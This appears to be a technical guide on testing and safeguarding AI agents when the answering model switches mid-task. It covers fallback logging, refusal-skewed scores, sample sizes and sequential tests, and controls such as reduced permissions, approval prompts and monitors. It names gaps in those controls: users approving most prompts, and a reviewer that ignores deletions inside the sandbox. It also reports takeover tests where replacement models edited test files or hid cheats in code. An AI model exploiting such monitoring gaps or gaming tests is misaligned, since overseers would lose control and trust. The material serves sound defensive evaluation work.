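Inspect is the UK AI Security Institute's software for running evaluations of models and agents. It can use Anthropic's safety fallback during a test, and UK AISI's *Fallbacks* describes what it records:

- For each response, it records the model requested, the model that answered and the number of requests that the fallback model served.
- In the message, it marks the point at which the model changed.
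- For each test run, it adds up the fallbacks, including those in subagents and in the models that grade the results.

Inspect also records steps that sticky routing sends directly to the fallback model, which carry no fallback marker from Anthropic.

If a team doesn't record fallbacks, its test score mixes the results of both models. Suppose Fable 5 breaks a rule in 1% of the runs it finishes, Opus 4.8 breaks it in 6% of the runs it takes over, and a fifth of all runs switch. The team would measure a violation rate of 2% and attribute it to Fable 5. If Anthropic then adjusted its classifier so that only a tenth of runs switched, the rate would fall to 1.5%, although neither model had changed.

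Refusals can distort a score too. By default, Inspect treats a refusal as an ordinary response. The agent usually stops, and the run typically scores zero, which is "indistinguishable from a genuine failure of the task". If the test counts violations, a refusal makes the agent look safer, because an agent that stops early has fewer chances to break a rule. Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 5% of complete runs, but refusals end 60 of 300 runs before anything risky happens. The other 240 runs would produce about 12 violations, and a team that divided by all 300 runs would report 4% instead of 5%.

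Inspect has an option that turns each refusal into an error. By default, the first error ends the whole evaluation, so the team must also set Inspect to continue after errors. The team should then report refused runs as a separate group, because dropping them would remove many of the riskiest tasks from the test.

The model that grades the runs may also refuse. If it won't grade a transcript that contains a cyberattack, the ungraded runs may be the ones with the worst violations. Inspect's refusal option can cover graders as well as the agent.

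Inspect can run these fallbacks only through Anthropic's API. It ignores the setting and gives a warning when a test runs on Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud service. A team has to force the switches itself if its agent runs on one of those services or if it wants to test an outage in its gateway.

### How many runs the team needs

Suppose B takes over in 300 independent runs and never breaks the rule. If its true violation rate were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when p is 0.99%, so the team can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. To lower this upper limit to 0.1%, the team would need about 3,000 runs without a violation. One violation in 300 runs would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

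The number of runs grows quickly with the number of models. Five models form 20 ordered pairs, because switching from A to B is different from switching from B to A. Testing three switch points for each pair gives 60 combinations, and running each combination 300 times takes 18,000 runs. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) puts the cost of a complex run on a leading model at $5 to $15, or $90,000 to $270,000 for the full set. Simple tasks can be far cheaper. Bhardwaj's own experiments cost about 3 cents per run, which would bring the full set to about $540.

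Even then, testing would probably miss some unsafe cells. If the true violation rate were 1% in all 60 cells, about three of them would show no violations in 300 runs each.

Many teams will want to know whether a switch makes the agent worse, rather than whether violations are below a fixed limit. The usual test looks for a difference, but *Humans vs. Machines* (2026) notes that "A difference test cannot show that two groups are the same." With 300 switched and 300 unswitched runs, such a test would miss a rise in violations from 2% to 4% more than half the time. A team that took "no significant difference" to mean the switch was harmless could easily approve a model that doubles the violation rate.

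A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. The team decides in advance how large a rise it would accept, called the margin, and approves the switch only if the data rule out a larger one. A sample-size formula that Bhardwaj gives for comparing two versions of an agent can be adapted to this test:

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / margin²

Here n is the number of runs in each group, and p₁ and p₂ are the expected violation rates without and with a switch. The value 1.645 limits the chance of approving a switch that raises the rate by the full margin to 5%. The value 0.842 gives an 80% chance of approving a switch that makes no difference. If both rates are 2% and the margin is 2 percentage points, n is 606, so one comparison takes about 1,200 runs.

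A margin of 2 points allows the violation rate to double, but a margin of half a point would need about 9,700 runs in each group. The test can reject a switch even when the true increase in violations is within the margin. With 606 runs in each group, B would pass only about 30% of the time if its true rate were 3%.

These figures assume independent runs, but repeated runs of one task tend to have similar results. Suppose a team runs 30 tasks ten times each, and results on the same task have a correlation of 0.2. By the standard correction, the 300 runs provide as much information as 300 / (1 + 9 × 0.2), or about 107, independent runs. If none of the 300 contained a violation, the 95% upper limit on the violation rate would be about 2.8% instead of 1%. Running new tasks is therefore usually more informative than repeating the same ones.

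*Stateful CARS* (2026) shows how unreliable results from a small set of tasks can be. It compared two versions of an agent in six experiments that all used the same 15 tasks. In two experiments with the same model setup, one version scored 0.133 lower than the other in the first and 0.133 higher in the second. Four of the six experiments failed a non-inferiority test because the uncertainty was wider than the margin, which indicated too little data rather than harm.

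Bhardwaj allows three verdicts: pass, fail and inconclusive. If an agent needs a success rate of 85% and succeeds in 90% of its runs, the verdict is inconclusive after 50 or 100 runs and a pass after 200. For safety, a team should keep a replacement with an inconclusive verdict off the approved list until the team has more data.

### Stopping a test early

A sequential test can save many runs because it checks the evidence after each one. Suppose the team knows A's violation rate is 2% and would reject B if its rate were 4%. The team keeps a running total, which falls by 0.021 after each clean run and rises by 0.693 after each violation. These numbers come from the natural logarithms of 0.96/0.98 and 0.04/0.02, which compare how likely each result is at the two rates.

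If B passes when the total reaches −2.77 and fails when it reaches 1.56, a model with a 4% violation rate has about a 5% chance of passing, and a model with a 2% rate has about a 20% chance of failing. B would pass if its first 135 runs were clean, or fail if three of its first 28 runs had violations. On average, the test would take about 300 runs if B's rate were 2% and 170 if it were 4%, compared with about 480 for a fixed-length test.

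### Choosing which cells to test first

Most agents don't need to be tested on all 20 pairs. If an agent has one main model and four backups, and every switch either leaves the main model or returns to it, only eight pairs can occur. With three switch points and 300 runs in each cell, testing those pairs takes 7,200 runs instead of 18,000. The team should add pairs of backups if one backup can fail over to another.

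The team can then rank the cells by how often the switch happens, how often a dangerous action follows and how much damage that action could do. Suppose safety fallbacks happen 200 times a month, and 10% come just before an irreversible action. Failovers happen 50 times a month, but 60% come just before one. If the possible damage is the same, the team should test the failovers first, because they leave a replacement model to handle 30 irreversible actions a month, compared with 20 for safety fallbacks.

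A short trial of every cell can find the most frequent problems. Thirty runs have a 96% chance of showing at least one violation if the true violation rate is 10%, but only 45% if it is 2%. A cell with no violations in 30 runs may therefore still have a 2% violation rate.

The testing team can also save runs by using the influence and susceptibility scores from Khraishi and colleagues. The team estimates both scores for each model from a small sample, then studies the model pairs whose results differ most from the prediction. This works better for common events, such as attempts to use a forbidden tool, than for rare violations, because with 30 runs per cell, most cells would have none.

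### Testing on new kinds of request

A replacement model can do well in tests but badly in use because real requests differ from the test requests. *False Floors* (Bhatti and Vaddina, 2026) measured this problem in tests of safety routers, which send each request to the model predicted to give the safest answer. Evaluators usually compare such a router with the safest single model. Some choose that model after seeing the test results, which no operator can do in practice.

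Bhatti and Vaddina used published results for 44 models on 393 harmful requests in seven categories. They picked the model that looked safest on one part of the data and compared it with the model that proved safest on the rest. When they divided the requests at random, the picked model's rate of harmful answers was 0.3 to 3.0 percentage points higher, depending on how many models there were to choose from. When they held out whole categories of request, the gap grew to between 4.5 and 11.3 points.

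The largest gap came from choosing among all 44 models. The model that looked safest on the known categories gave harmful answers to 11.3% of requests from the new categories. In each of those tests, at least one other model gave no harmful answers, but nobody could have identified it from the known categories.

The routers had the same difficulty. The AUROC for predicting which requests a model would answer harmfully was 0.86 for requests from familiar categories and 0.65 for those from new ones. With new categories, the tuned router usually sent every request to a single model. An operator who expects unfamiliar requests may therefore gain little by using a safety router instead of one well-tested backup.

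The size of the effect is uncertain. Only three of the seven safety datasets Bhatti and Vaddina examined passed the test they had set in advance. The gap was 11.3 points when an answer counted as harmful if either of two judges rated it harmful, but 1.2 points when only one of those judges was used.

They recommend that evaluators state which groups of requests they held out, choose the comparison model without looking at the test data, report separately any comparison with a model chosen in hindsight, and publish the result for each request. A team testing the billing agent could choose its backup model on file and database tasks, then score it on email and payment tasks. The team should also check how often the backup refuses harmless requests, because the model with the lowest rate of harmful answers refused them 1.62 times as often as the typical model.

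Teams need to test attacks on each model separately, since an attacker who knows which model is answering can choose wording that suits it. Bhatti and Vaddina found no published evaluation of switching models mid-task during an attack, so a team that runs one has no published results to compare with its own.

### Comparing the responses to a switch

After testing how risky a switch is, the operator must decide how the agent should respond to one. The table compares seven responses.

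| Response | What it protects against | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pause the task | Any further action by an untested model | Delay and half-finished work |
| Allow only tested replacements | Models that did badly in tests | Test runs, and more outages with no permitted backup |
| Reduce tool permissions | Destructive actions by the new model | Some tasks can't finish |
| Require approval for irreversible actions | Mistakes that the reviewer recognises | Reviewers' time |
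| Enforce limits in software outside the model | Breaking rules that someone can state exactly | Set-up and upkeep for every tool |
| Re-check inherited work | Errors that the first model left | Extra model calls |
| Load a threshold set for the new model | Too many alarms, or too few | Preparation for each backup |

Software limits are the best foundation because they apply whichever model is running, even if nobody notices the switch. In Claude Code, for example, a rule that denies a tool applies in every permission mode, including the one that skips most other checks. However, software limits take work to maintain. Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but "high-maintenance" because each new capability needs configuring and network access weakens the isolation.

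Reducing permissions after a switch disrupts the task less than pausing it. The billing agent could still read files, run tests and draft changes, but not delete anything or send email. The operator would restore the other tools once the original model returned or a person had checked the work. This requires a reliable signal that the model has changed, so it does not protect against a covert replacement.

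A list of tested replacements, such as the one Sierra uses, works only if each name on it still refers to the version that was tested. The operator should list exact versions where the provider offers them, and repeat at least the short trial after a change to the model, the harness or the provider's classifiers. A short list makes it more likely that every permitted model will be unavailable at once, so the agent needs a plan for that case.

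### The limits of human approval

Asking a person to approve each action gives much less protection than it seems to. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, quoted by Willison, describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among ordinary prompts. Only 13.6% refused it, while auto mode's classifier would have blocked 89% of those commands. Anthropic was testing its own product, but the testers' low refusal rate doesn't depend on how good the classifier is.

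An operator can keep approval prompts rare by requiring them only for actions the agent can't undo. Each prompt should show that the model has changed and exactly what the action will affect. People may pay more attention to a few prompts than to dozens of routine ones, although the study didn't test this.

An automated reviewer can handle the rest. Blocking one action need not end the task, since OpenAI reports that Codex found an acceptable solution after more than half of denials. Codex stops the current turn after three denials in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews. Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. These limits also help after a switch, because a new model that keeps attempting forbidden actions will soon reach them. OpenAI warns that its reviewer is "not a deterministic security guarantee" and examines only requests to cross the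 sandbox boundary, so the reviewer wouldn't stop the agent from deleting a file inside the folder where it is allowed to work.

### Checking work after a handoff

Monitoring matters most during the new model's first few steps. Khraishi and colleagues recommend recording which model wrote each turn and directly monitoring the first turns after a switch. A monitor can check those turns only if it has already loaded the new model's threshold.

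A list of file changes is a cheap way to check inherited work, though in the takeover tests it exposed edited test files much better than cheats hidden in ordinary code. The form of the handoff also affects cost. When Opus took over from Haiku in the experiments by Ganz and colleagues, each of its steps cost 2.2 times as much with the full history as with Haiku's summary. When Haiku took over from Opus with only the edited files, it needed 1.6 times as many steps as with a summary, probably because it had to work out again what Opus already knew. A summary is therefore a reasonable way to save money in either direction, provided the harness adds the user's restrictions and a list of irreversible actions word for word.

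### When stopping causes harm

Pausing an agent may be unsafe if the situation can get worse while it waits. Suppose a security agent is responding to a break-in and has locked 40 of 100 stolen accounts. The agent mentions passwords and attack tools in its requests, so a provider's classifier flags them. OpenAI acknowledges that its checks may sometimes flag defensive work. If the agent stops, the attacker keeps the other 60 accounts and may know that someone is responding. Letting a less reliable model lock those accounts could be much safer, because a person can unlock any account it locks by mistake.

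The operator can compare the expected cost of continuing with the backup model to the cost of pausing. If the backup has a 2% chance of causing $50,000 of damage during the rest of a task, continuing has an expected cost of $1,000, so pausing is worthwhile only if it would cost less than that. The damage estimate should include irreparable damage.

For tasks that are dangerous to leave half-done, the operator can prepare a safe way to stop. The security agent could keep an up-to-date list of the stolen accounts, and an ordinary program could lock any that were still open if the model became unavailable. A database agent could save a copy of the data before each change, so that a program could restore it. Neither program needs a language model, so both can still run when every model on the approved list is down.
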